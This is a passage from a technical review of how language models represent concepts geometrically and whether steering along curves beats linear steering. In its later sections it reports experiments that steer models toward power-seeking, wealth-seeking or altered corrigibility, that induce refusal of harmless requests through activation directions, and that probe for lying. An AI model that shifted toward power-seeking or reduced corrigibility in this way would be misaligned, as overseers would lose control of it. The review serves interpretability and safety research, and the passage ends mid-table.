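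In questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons multiply an input from the starting point by an input from the number to add. The trigonometric identity needs such products, so these neurons may perform part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. In ordinary addition, however, both inputs to each neuron depend on both numbers.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the same result, presents it as proof that networks compute with geometric structures. That is compatible with the finding about months, because the circles in that result represent numbers, not months. The month circle may still help the model identify August, since none of these experiments tests how the model turns "August" into 8. They also don't explain how it turns 14 into February.

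The steering evidence is weaker than the patching evidence. Feucht and colleagues moved activations around the number circles to change the sum, and on average the answers shifted as predicted. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

The weekday results are also hard to interpret. Patching worked best if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models, or questions such as "four months before July", might involve the month circle.

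### When the clearest layer is not the one in use

A shape can also matter at one layer but not another. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between activations for the numbers 4 to 20 in six models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as a typical step between neighbours, while steps around 15 were about average. This uneven spacing doesn't require curvature.

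In one of the models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Cacioli trained a probe at each layer to separate one-digit from two-digit numbers. He then pushed activations along the probe's direction and measured how much this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger.

| Layer | Effect of the push | Effect in random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
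| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The extra distance between 9 and 10 was clearest in the middle and later layers, but the push had its largest effect at layer 5. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry is not the one that most affects the model's output.

The size of the push could explain part of this result. Cacioli made it proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector. To separate two groups a distance D apart along the probe's direction, the weights need a length of only about 1/D. A push of that length covers about 1/D² of the gap, so doubling the separation makes the push four times weaker relative to the gap. The effect of random pushes also shrank with depth, and at layer 23 Cacioli's push was still 34 times as effective as a random one. Moving activations by the same fraction of the gap at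 every layer would be a fairer test.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a companion study, reports a similar pattern for the size of numbers. In Llama, a push along the direction for size had 4.1 times the effect of a random push at layer 5, but only 1.2 times at layer 23, where the geometry was clearest. In Mistral 7B, the ratio fell only from 2.9 to 2.3. Cacioli notes that a single straight direction could miss other ways later layers use the same information.

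The weekday experiments by Feucht and colleagues are a cleaner example because they replaced whole activations, so the size of a push doesn't matter. Replacing the activation at the starting day's token had no effect after about layer 17, by which point the model appears to have copied the day to the last token. Yet the weekday circle could still be detected at the original token in later layers, even though the model no longer needed the information from that position.

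### Edits that turn a robot's wrist the wrong way

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce movements for a robot. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies one called MolmoBot, mostly in simulation. The robot's wrist can turn from −172.8 to +172.8 degrees. The activations for these angles lie on an open arc instead of a circle, so the two ends of the range are far apart in the model even though they are only about 14 degrees apart physically. This is probably because this part of the model receives the angle as an ordinary number that doesn't wrap round.

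The researchers trained a small network to map the arc onto a circle, so they could change the represented angle by the same amount from any starting point. For each degree they added, the model's next movement turned the wrist about 0.33 degrees the other way. When they kept the edit in place throughout, the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edit. The activation represents where the wrist is, so the model corrected an error that didn't exist.

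For the gripper, the researchers searched for changes to the activations that would reverse the command to open or close without moving the arm. About 70% of the variance in these changes lay along one direction, but moving the activations along that direction alone moved the arm as well as reversing the command. Both the wrist and the gripper could be read from the activations, so a probe would not have revealed that editing them has such different effects.

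Other variables had straighter geometry. The positions of the gripper and the target each occupied a nearly flat three-dimensional subspace. Distance to the target was represented along two almost perpendicular directions, one for distances below 15 cm and one for larger distances. Similar arrangements appeared in two other models on data from real robots, although the agreement was weakest for the wrist. The wrist edits, which were tested only on MolmoBot in simulation, show that the model uses the angle but don't establish that it needs the arc.

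### Testing for use

These experiments test several different claims, and only some of them concern the shape itself.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe or plot the activations | The information is present | Whether later layers use it |
| Delete a subspace | Something in it affects the output | Which information matters, and in what form |
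| Swap in another value | The model reads that value there | Whether the arrangement of values matters |
| Replace activations with points on a fitted shape | The shape preserves what the model needs | How the model computes with it |
| Trace how the weights transform the shape | A specific operation relies on the arrangement | Whether other mechanisms also contribute |

The fourth test needs to include competing shapes with the same number of dimensions and a version with the values shuffled. Otherwise, any sufficiently flexible fit could pass.

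Researchers can also look for cases where two shapes predict different behaviour. A circle of twelve months puts 3 and 15 at the same point, while a representation of the sum keeps them apart, so patching the model's representation of the result into an addition problem can distinguish the two shapes. This test can rule out the circle as an explanation even when the circle is easy to see and the model answers correctly.

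Negative results need controls too. An edit may fail because it is too small for the layer being edited, because the model has already copied the information to another token, or because the information takes a different form in that layer. Before concluding that a model doesn't use a shape, researchers should show that an edit of similar relative size works elsewhere in the same network.

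## Does steering along a curve control outputs better than steering in a straight line?

Linear steering between distant weekdays takes activations through the middle of the circle, far from any day. Manifold steering is meant to avoid this by following the curve. In tests with weekdays, months and other ordered concepts, it keeps outputs closer to the model's usual ones on the way from one answer to another. There is much less evidence that it is better at producing a chosen answer, because both paths usually end at the same point. The curves in this section have only extrinsic curvature. Some of the methods also use metrics that researchers compute after training.

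### Two fitted curves

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, near the end of the network. They did the same for months, letters and ages. Their method has four steps:

1. Reduce the activations to their first 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per day.
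3. Fit a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through these points. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
4. Choose 50 points along the curve between two days, put each into the model in place of the original 64 components, and record the output.

The fitted curve is the activation manifold. The researchers supplied the order of the points for letters and ages, but for weekdays and months they took it from each point's angle in the first two components. Linear steering moves between the same two averages in a straight line.

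To judge the outputs, they fitted a second curve to the outputs the model gives without any intervention. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. Taking the square root of every probability places the outputs on a sphere, as with the Fisher metric earlier. The distance between two outputs p and q is then the Hellinger distance, |√p − √q|/√2. The second curve, called the behaviour manifold, is a spline through the average output for each answer. For weekdays it is also a loop, because the model assigns some of its leftover probability to neighbouring days.

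They first measured three distances between each pair of points, without steering: the distance along the activation curve, the straight-line distance between the activations, and the distance along the output curve. The table shows how well each of the first two correlates with the third. The last two columns show how far outputs strayed from the output curve during steering, summed over the 50 points. The distance at each point is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p is the steered output and q is the nearest output on the curve.

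| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, manifold steering | Deviation, linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Manifold steering reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8 on average. As the activation moved along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. As it moved along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of the line, tokens that weren't possible answers sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

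The weekday deviations are small in absolute terms. Divided by 50, they are 0.019 per point for linear steering and 0.007 for manifold steering, about the distances from a 50:50 split between two answers to splits of 69:31 and 62:38. The difference is larger for ages. If the natural output were a single certain answer, the average deviation would correspond to moving 42% of the probability to other answers under linear steering and 19% under manifold steering.

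Linear steering also replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 components. This difference can't explain the advantage in the weekday and letter tasks. The 49 weekday questions span at most 48 dimensions around their average, and the 48 letter questions at most 47, so 64 components contain everything that varies between the questions in each task. The advantage was about as large in these two tasks (2.7 and 2.9 times) as for months and ages (3.0 and 2.6 times), where the difference could matter.

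### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing 20 outputs along the behaviour curve between two answers and then searching for a path of activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and could change 32 of the 64 components.

They used R² to score how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, with 1 meaning that the path lies exactly on it. The score was 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored 0.23 to 0.42. This is stronger evidence than the forward test because the search doesn't use the average activations between the two ends. However, the score counts only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so the path could stray in other directions without lowering the score.

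### Three metrics for steering

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three kinds of path as geodesics, each under a different metric:

| Path | Metric at activation h |
|---|---|
| Straight line | I |
| Along the activation curve | (α e^(−E(h)) + β)⁻¹ I |
| Found from the outputs | JᵀMJ + εI |

The second row is a density metric, where e^(−E(h)) is proportional to the density of natural activations near h, and α and β are positive constants. The third row is a pullback metric, where M is the metric on the outputs, plus a small term εI that gives a nonzero length to steps that don't change the output. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that these two metrics give approximately the same paths.

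Neither metric guarantees this. In the experiments, manifold steering followed the spline rather than a geodesic computed from the density of activations, which might take a different route. Suppose each day's activations fill a ball, and the metric counts distance inside the balls as almost zero and distance everywhere else as normal. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the route from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday is then shorter than the straight line only if the balls have a radius of more than 0.16.

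Under the output metric, the shortest path through the space of all outputs can also skip intermediate answers. If the model is certain of each answer, every answer is a corner of the square-root sphere, 90 degrees from all the others. Going directly from age 36 to age 91 then covers 90 degrees, while passing through 60 covers 180. The reverse test avoided this problem by taking its targets from the behaviour curve.

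*FishBack* (2026) raises a related objection: methods like this one take their geometry from collected activations, not from the model itself, and don't guarantee that the resulting path is optimal.

### How much does the order explain?

The high correlations are weaker evidence about geometry than they seem. If points are evenly spaced along two curves, distances along one are exactly proportional to distances along the other, whatever shapes the curves have. Even if every gap on both curves varied independently by about 30%, the correlation across 91 ages would still be about 0.99.

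A low correlation for straight-line distances can also occur without a meaningful curve. If all the activations were equally far apart, like unrelated points in a high-dimensional space, straight-line distances would contain no information about their order, but distances along a curve drawn through them in order would still increase steadily.

The orderly transitions have a similar explanation. If we fit a spline through the average activations that lead a model to say "copper", "jazz", "Norway" and "spoon", in that order, steering along it should produce the four words in sequence, because the model should say the corresponding word near each average. There is no reason to expect a straight line from "copper" to "spoon" to pass near the other two averages. The spline's outputs would therefore look more natural than the line's when compared with a behaviour curve fitted in the same order,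 even though the words don't form a curve in any useful sense.

Sudden jumps can also happen in a linear representation. If the difference between two answers' logits rises steadily from −10 to 10 along a path, the second answer's probability goes from 10% to 90% within 22% of the path.

Three controls would help to separate these explanations:

- Researchers could shuffle the order of the answers and fit both curves again. If the results were just as good, the calendar order would not be responsible for them.
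- They could connect neighbouring averages with short straight lines. On the ideal weekday circle, these lines never come closer to the centre than 0.90 of the radius, compared with 0.22 for the direct line from Monday to Thursday. If this path worked as well as the spline, the benefit would come from the intermediate points and not from the bend between them.
- They could leave some ages out when fitting the curve and test whether steering to the gap produces the missing ages.

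*Single Token Geometry 04*, a blog post promoting a rival theory of neural networks, also criticises the paper for not explaining why the two sets of distances match. The post uses that theory to explain the match, but equal spacing would account for much of it without the theory.

### A grid and a car

A two-dimensional concept is a harder test, because the surface fitted to the activations and the surface fitted to the outputs must have matching proportions in both directions. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words on it. By the end of the walk, the model tends to predict words from neighbouring squares. The researchers then fitted the two surfaces.

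Distances along the two sheets had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a larger grid wrapped into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. If one of the 5-by-5 sheets were evenly spaced and the other stretched to twice the width, the correlation would be about 0.88, so the 0.99 result is better evidence of matching geometry than the results for curves. It still depends partly on the researchers' decision to use the true grid coordinates to fit both sheets.

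Moving the activation along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the predicted position in that direction and left the other coordinate almost unchanged. This is more useful than an orderly list of weekdays, because control over one property is of little use if it disturbs another. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped weekday questions by the size of the number to add. Larger numbers made the model less certain and moved the weekday circle elsewhere in representation space. Steering around one of these circles changed the day but kept the model's uncertainty roughly the same.

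The last experiment used a small video model that predicts the next frame as a car moves through a valley. Activations for positions at the far wall are close to those for positions near the goal, so the activation curve nearly closes into a loop. The correlation with distances along the behaviour curve was 0.06 for straight-line distances between activations and 0.99 for distances along the activation curve.

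However, the researchers derived these "behaviour" distances from the model's activations, not from its predicted frames. They calculated a probability for each position from the distance between the current activation and the average activation for that position, so the two curves match partly because one is computed from the other. The decoded frames are more convincing. They show the car moving smoothly up the hill under manifold steering, and blurred or in an ambiguous position under linear steering.

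### Steering a mean without changing the spread

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a clearer side effect of linear steering. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. They call these probabilities the model's belief about the data, and they call the corresponding set of activations a belief manifold.

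When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations followed a curve. Varying the standard deviation gave a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. The next test tried to change only the mean, by steering from the activations for 300 towards those for 700. Steering in a straight line made the outputs much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along a spline kept the standard deviation close to 100.

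Steering in a straight line does not inevitably produce this extra spread. The logarithm of a normal distribution's probability at x is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Averaging this expression for means of 300 and 700 gives the expression for a mean of 500 with the same σ, apart from a constant that the softmax ignores. If the model's logits had exactly this form and were linear in its activations, the midpoint of the straight line would give the correct distribution. The extra spread must therefore come from the model's departures from these conditions, perhaps in its logits for very unlikely numbers.

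Wide outputs can also occur naturally, without steering. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 more numbers to settle. Whether an output counts as natural therefore depends on which prompts researchers use as a reference.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to build a curved path from probes. They trained a probe for each mean and gradually shifted the steering direction from one probe to the next. This preserved the standard deviation only for means between about 300 and 500.

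They also tested whether adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other would predict the activation for any combination of mean and standard deviation, as it would if the two had independent effects. The predictions did not match the real activations. A curve fitted at one standard deviation may therefore be wrong at another, and researchers might have to collect data for every combination, which would mean 1,000 combinations for three properties with ten values each.

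### A metric learned without labels

Manifold steering requires knowing the answer to each prompt. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They train a small encoder so that straight-line distances in its output space match the Hellinger distances between the language model's outputs. They then use the encoder's pullback metric to approximate the output metric described above with little computation. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but not a label for each prompt or an order for the answers.

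They tested it on the same four tasks, with a larger set of paraphrased prompts. The output deviations in the table are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the prompts and interventions differ.

| Path | Weekdays (7 answers) | Months (12) | Letters (22) | Ages (91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Spline through labelled averages | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
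| Learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

The learned metric did much better with few answers and worse with many. The paper also reports that it made the target answer more likely than the other methods did. At the end of the path, the target weekday had a probability of 0.20, against 0.05 for both other methods. For ages, the probabilities were 0.79 and 0.14.

The shape of the path can't explain this second result, because all the paths end at the same average activation. The difference is that the learned method replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the others replaced only 64 components. As expected, the spline and the straight line had identical scores at the end. The researchers also tried 22 encoders confined to the 64 components, but none steered better than the straight line.

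The same difference may explain much of the lower deviation for weekdays. At about 95% of the points on the spline and the straight line, the most likely token wasn't a weekday. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal and suggest testing straight lines and splines in all 4,096 dimensions next. Without that test, their results don't show that the learned geometry helps.

A comparison of the encoder with the exact output metric, using weekdays as the test case, produced two paths that differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. But both searches started from the straight line, so the paths would also agree this closely if neither had moved far from it.

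The failure on ages fits the earlier argument about the square-root sphere. When answers overlap little, an output metric favours going directly from one to another. The learned path passed through only 14% of the ages in between, while the spline passed through 95%. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the other methods had lower deviations on the larger tasks because they mostly failed to steer. That explanation doesn't fit the ages, where every method made the target the most likely answer at the end of every path.

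The table is also the closest thing to a replication of the original spline result, and it shows almost no advantage for the spline over the straight line. The weekday comparison isn't a fair test, since neither method reliably produced weekdays. The age comparison counts more against manifold steering, because both methods reached the target and the straight line still had slightly lower deviation.

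### Natural outputs or the right output?

An intervention can have low deviation without steering the output successfully. Deviation measures the distance from an output to the nearest point on the behaviour curve, regardless of which point the output was supposed to have reached by then, so an intervention that did nothing would score very well.

If the goal is to make the model answer "Thursday", the route doesn't matter. Both paths end at the average activation for Thursday, so researchers can substitute that average in one step. A curve helps when they want an intermediate value, such as an age for which they have no average, or want to change a property gradually without disturbing others. The experiments with the grid and the normal distributions are therefore stronger evidence that curved steering is useful in practice than the weekday experiments are.

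Steering along a curve also has little advantage for short moves, such as those between neighbouring weekdays, where the arc and chord hardly differ. Raval and colleagues similarly found, in synthetic data with adjustable curvature, that the advantage of their curved method grew with curvature. Linear steering broke down only above a curvature of about 8, on a scale that went up to 20. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the weekday experiment, also says that linear steering works when the concept lies on a straight line.

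### Better straight lines

The linear method in these comparisons is usually the difference between two averages, which isn't necessarily the best straight line available. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analyse what makes a direction effective. Suppose we want to raise the total probability P of the tokens associated with a concept. For a small step v in the activation, the change in P is approximately

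σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv is the change in the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor is large if the step changes the output at all, and the third is positive if it changes the output in the intended direction.

The second factor equals √(P(1 − P)) and depends only on the current output. It is 0.5 when P is 50% but 0.01 when P is 0.01%, so the same push has a fiftieth of the effect. Following a curve doesn't remove this limit. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%.

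In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the outputs were sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions in a typical activation, roughly 1% of the total. These directions changed with the context. When Shafran and Geva restricted linear probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy at detecting concepts fell by 3%.

Choosing a better direction can therefore improve steering substantially without any curve. These gains can't be compared directly with the factor of 2.8 for manifold steering, because Shafran and Geva measured how strongly the model expressed a concept, not how natural its outputs were. A fair comparison would use the same data for both methods, replace the same part of the activation, tune the straight line as carefully as the curve, and measure both how well each method reaches the target and its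 side effects.

Such a comparison would also need harder concepts than those in the four main tasks, where the concept is the next token itself. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as still untested. These traits appear over whole responses, so a test can't rely on the probabilities of a single token.

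## Are honesty, persona and other safety-relevant traits represented in curved form?

There is little evidence so far that safety-relevant traits such as honesty and persona are represented in curved form. Single directions can detect and control several of these traits, and when they fail, it is often because a second direction is missing. Some curved methods have outperformed straight ones on personas and on traits such as power-seeking, but the experiments rarely show that curvature is the reason.

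### One direction for truth

Researchers usually study how a model represents truth by training a linear probe to separate its activations for simple true and false statements. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a direction computed from average activations, as in linear steering, also separated true from false statements about some other kinds of fact.

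These probes can fail badly on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 separated true plain statements from false ones almost perfectly, but had an AUC close to 0 on sentences containing "not". An AUC of 0.5 would be chance, so the probes were consistently labelling true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

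*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work that explains this failure with a two-dimensional subspace for truth. A simple version shows how that could work. Let g be the direction for truth, and let s, at right angles to g, be a direction for whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. In plain statements the two always agree, so a probe learns g + s. In negated statements they are opposed, because "Paris is not in France" is false although the words belong together. True and false negated statements therefore differ along g − s, and the probe scores that difference as

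(g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

This is negative if s is longer than g and positive if g is longer. Two directions whose lengths change from layer to layer can therefore reproduce both the failure and the recovery without any curvature.

Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes studies in which the truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data. Training on more than 40 datasets largely solved the problem. The paper proposes that models have both general truth directions and specialised ones. This would rule out a single truth direction, but the account is still linear.

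### The Assistant Axis

Models may also treat truthfulness as part of the character they are playing. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* describes work arguing that models learn to group truthful and untruthful personas from their training text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each role. In all three models, the roles varied most along a direction from fantastical characters to roles that resemble an ordinary AI assistant.

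They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the model behaving normally minus the average over the roles. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If the activation's position along the axis is below τ, the method raises it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. In the Qwen and Llama models, capping 8 and 16 layers respectively reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four capability benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. This is still a larger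 and more practical safety result than any from the curved steering methods in this section, and it needs only one straight direction per layer.

A model's position on the axis only partly predicts how harmful its answers will be. Its position after one reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the next question. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A second straight direction might be enough to separate them.

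### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can refuse a request without representing it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two token positions in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. They clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse at the last token before the reply, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn.

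The researchers computed one direction at each position. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. To tell the two apart, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This difference suggests that the two directions represent different concepts.

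This is better evidence than the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was about 0.1, but Zhao and colleagues measured them at different tokens, which could itself have lowered the similarity. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a check by also computing both directions from the tokens of the model's reply. Around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, all four directions were close together. In a late layer, the two harmfulness directions still resembled each other, as did the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles. *HARC* found this structure in five model families.

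Refusal also spans several directions, according to work that Raval and colleagues cite. These findings don't require curved representations, but a linear account of safety needs more than one direction per behaviour and has to specify the layer and the token.

### What these traits lack

Everyone agrees that there are seven weekdays, what order they come in and which answer is right. Safety-relevant traits differ in all three respects.

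There is no agreed list of the values that honesty can take. It might range from complete candour to outright lying, or it might consist of separate kinds of behaviour, such as omission, flattery and fabrication. Most datasets use only two classes, honest and dishonest. The average representations of two classes always lie on a straight line, so they can't show whether honesty is represented along a curve.

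Many traits, unlike age, also have no natural order. For example, there is no obvious way to order the personas of a teacher, a ghost and a whistleblower. Researchers can still order personas by connecting those with similar activations, but then the order comes from the geometry they want to test.

The ground truth for honesty is also weak. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie probe with an AUC of 1.0 when trained on one subject, such as history, and tested on others, such as geography, but warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template instead of deception. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a related problem in which researchers tell a model to deceive, and probes can then track the answer it was told to give instead of the truth. Such a mistake would be obvious for weekdays, but an honesty probe can score perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

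### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues tried to steer such traits along curves in activation space. The distortion ratios that motivated their method do not establish curvature, as an earlier section explained, but the method could still work. It relies on kernel PCA, a version of PCA that first adds nonlinear combinations of the original coordinates. For a single number x, the simplest kernel they use is

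(xy + 1)² = (x², √2x, 1)·(y², √2y, 1)

so comparing two numbers with this kernel amounts to taking a dot product in a space that also contains their squares. A straight line in the larger space can correspond to a curve in the original one. The method has four steps:

1. Collect activations for answers that show a trait and answers that don't, and use kernel PCA to reduce them to 20 coordinates.
2. Average the coordinates of each class and find the direction from one average to the other.
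3. For each new token, convert the activation to the 20 coordinates and back, and record what is lost.
4. Move the coordinates along the direction, convert them back and restore the lost part.

The conversion back is only approximate, because most points in the larger space don't correspond exactly to any activation.

Raval and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with two answer options, using Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The table shows the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that matches the trait.

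| Trait | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

Curveball did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was corrigibility in Llama, although in Phi, Curveball's largest gain was on corrigibility. If the method works because of a trait's geometry, that geometry must differ greatly between models.

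The linear results for Phi are suspiciously low. Linear steering can change this model's behaviour, since it raised Phi's scores for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness by 61 to 90 points out of 100. The steering strengths or the layer may not have suited the multiple-choice questions. On the four tones, Curveball beat linear steering only for sadness in Llama, and for rudeness and sadness in Phi. Llama's rudeness score rose by 86 points with linear steering and by 26 with Curveball.

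The questions also don't test the traits well. A language model wrote them and was instructed to make the contrast as strong as possible. In one example, the "wealth-seeking" answer is to charge for premium features, and in another, the "self-aware" answer is that an AI doesn't eat breakfast. A model's choice of such an answer is weak evidence of how it would act if it had a chance to gain money or power.

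Raval and colleagues argue that Curveball works because different regions of activation space need different steering directions. They divided the activations for corrigibility into clusters and found that the best straight direction for each cluster differed considerably from the overall one. This suggests a simpler method: give each cluster its own straight direction. If that worked as well as Curveball, the benefit would come from adapting to the prompt, not from following a curve.

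Their experiment on artificial spheres doesn't settle this either. They increased the curvature by shrinking the spheres but kept the same range of steering strengths. Relative to the size of the sphere, a given straight push was 200 times larger at the highest curvature than at the lowest, so it was much more likely to overshoot. Curveball converted back using a weighted average of the original points, which limits overshooting. Scaling the push to the size of the sphere would make the comparison fairer.

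### Two thousand personas

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) avoid the two-class problem by studying about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters. They asked each persona 40 questions, subtracted the model's activations for a neutral prompt, and averaged the results. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The personas varied in roughly 15 to 23 dimensions.

Their distance measure starts with a local metric, which makes steps short in directions where similar personas vary a lot and long in directions where they vary little. A graph then links each persona to its nearest neighbours, and the distance between two personas is the length of the shortest route along the links. The researchers compute these distances after training, from the personas they collected.

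The personas' answers to 150 new questions were compared to test whether distances in the model predict behaviour. Each test item has three personas: an anchor, one that behaves similarly to it and one that behaves very differently. A distance measure is correct if it places the similar persona closer to the anchor, so guessing would score 50%.

| Distance | Unequal directions | Follows the graph | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
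|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | No | No | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | No | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Isomap | No | Yes | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The full method also did about 5 points better than Euclidean distance when the researchers counted only multiple-choice answers, so the gain doesn't depend on how they compared free text. But it still got almost a third of the items wrong in Llama, even though the researchers had chosen personas with very different behaviour. On a sample of 200 items, human judges who read some of the personas' answers agreed with the labels 86% of the time.

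### How much of the gain comes from curvature?

Xu and colleagues divide the gain into three steps, going down the table. They attribute the step from Mahalanobis to Isomap, which is 1.5 points in Llama, to curvature. But Isomap both adds the graph and drops the unequal weighting of directions, so this step mixes a gain with a loss.

In the table's Llama results, measuring distance along the graph adds 3.7 points to the Euclidean score and 3.9 to the Mahalanobis score. Weighting directions unequally adds 2.2 points without the graph and 2.4 with it, so the graph accounts for roughly 60% of the total 6.1-point gain. But this estimate is uncertain, because the full method with directions weighted equally, which should closely resemble Isomap, scored only 63.8%. If that figure is right, the graph alone adds only 1.7 points.

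Even the graph's share isn't necessarily due to curvature. A graph can improve distances by avoiding regions with no personas, and flat space can have such regions too. Some of the 3.9 points could also come from the full method letting the metric vary from place to place, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses the same metric everywhere.

Graph distances also exceed straight-line distances when points are sparse, even in flat space. Suppose we draw 2,000 points from a normal distribution in 20 dimensions and link each to its 110 nearest neighbours, about as many as Xu and colleagues used for Llama. The furthest of these neighbours is roughly three-quarters as far away as a typical random point. Most routes therefore consist of a few long hops that don't line up, which makes them longer than the straight line.

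The paper does estimate intrinsic curvature, using a measure called Ollivier–Ricci curvature. It is positive when the neighbourhoods of two linked personas are closer together than the personas themselves, and negative when they are further apart. Professions such as teacher and doctor tended to have positive values, and fictional characters negative ones. The difference persisted among personas in equally dense regions. But researchers also use this measure to find communities in networks, because links within a cluster tend to be positive and links between clusters negative. The result may therefore show only that professions form clusters. The random-point control described earlier could test this explanation if matching clusters were added to the random points.

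Xu and colleagues also steered models from one persona to another. They included a control that was missing from the work on weekdays and ages: a method that followed the graph through real personas without smoothing the path into a curve. The table gives results for Llama on the quarter of persona pairs with the largest gap between graph distance and straight-line distance.

| Path | Consistency of replies | Steady change in personality scores |
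|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Through real personas, unsmoothed | 0.67 | 0.58 |
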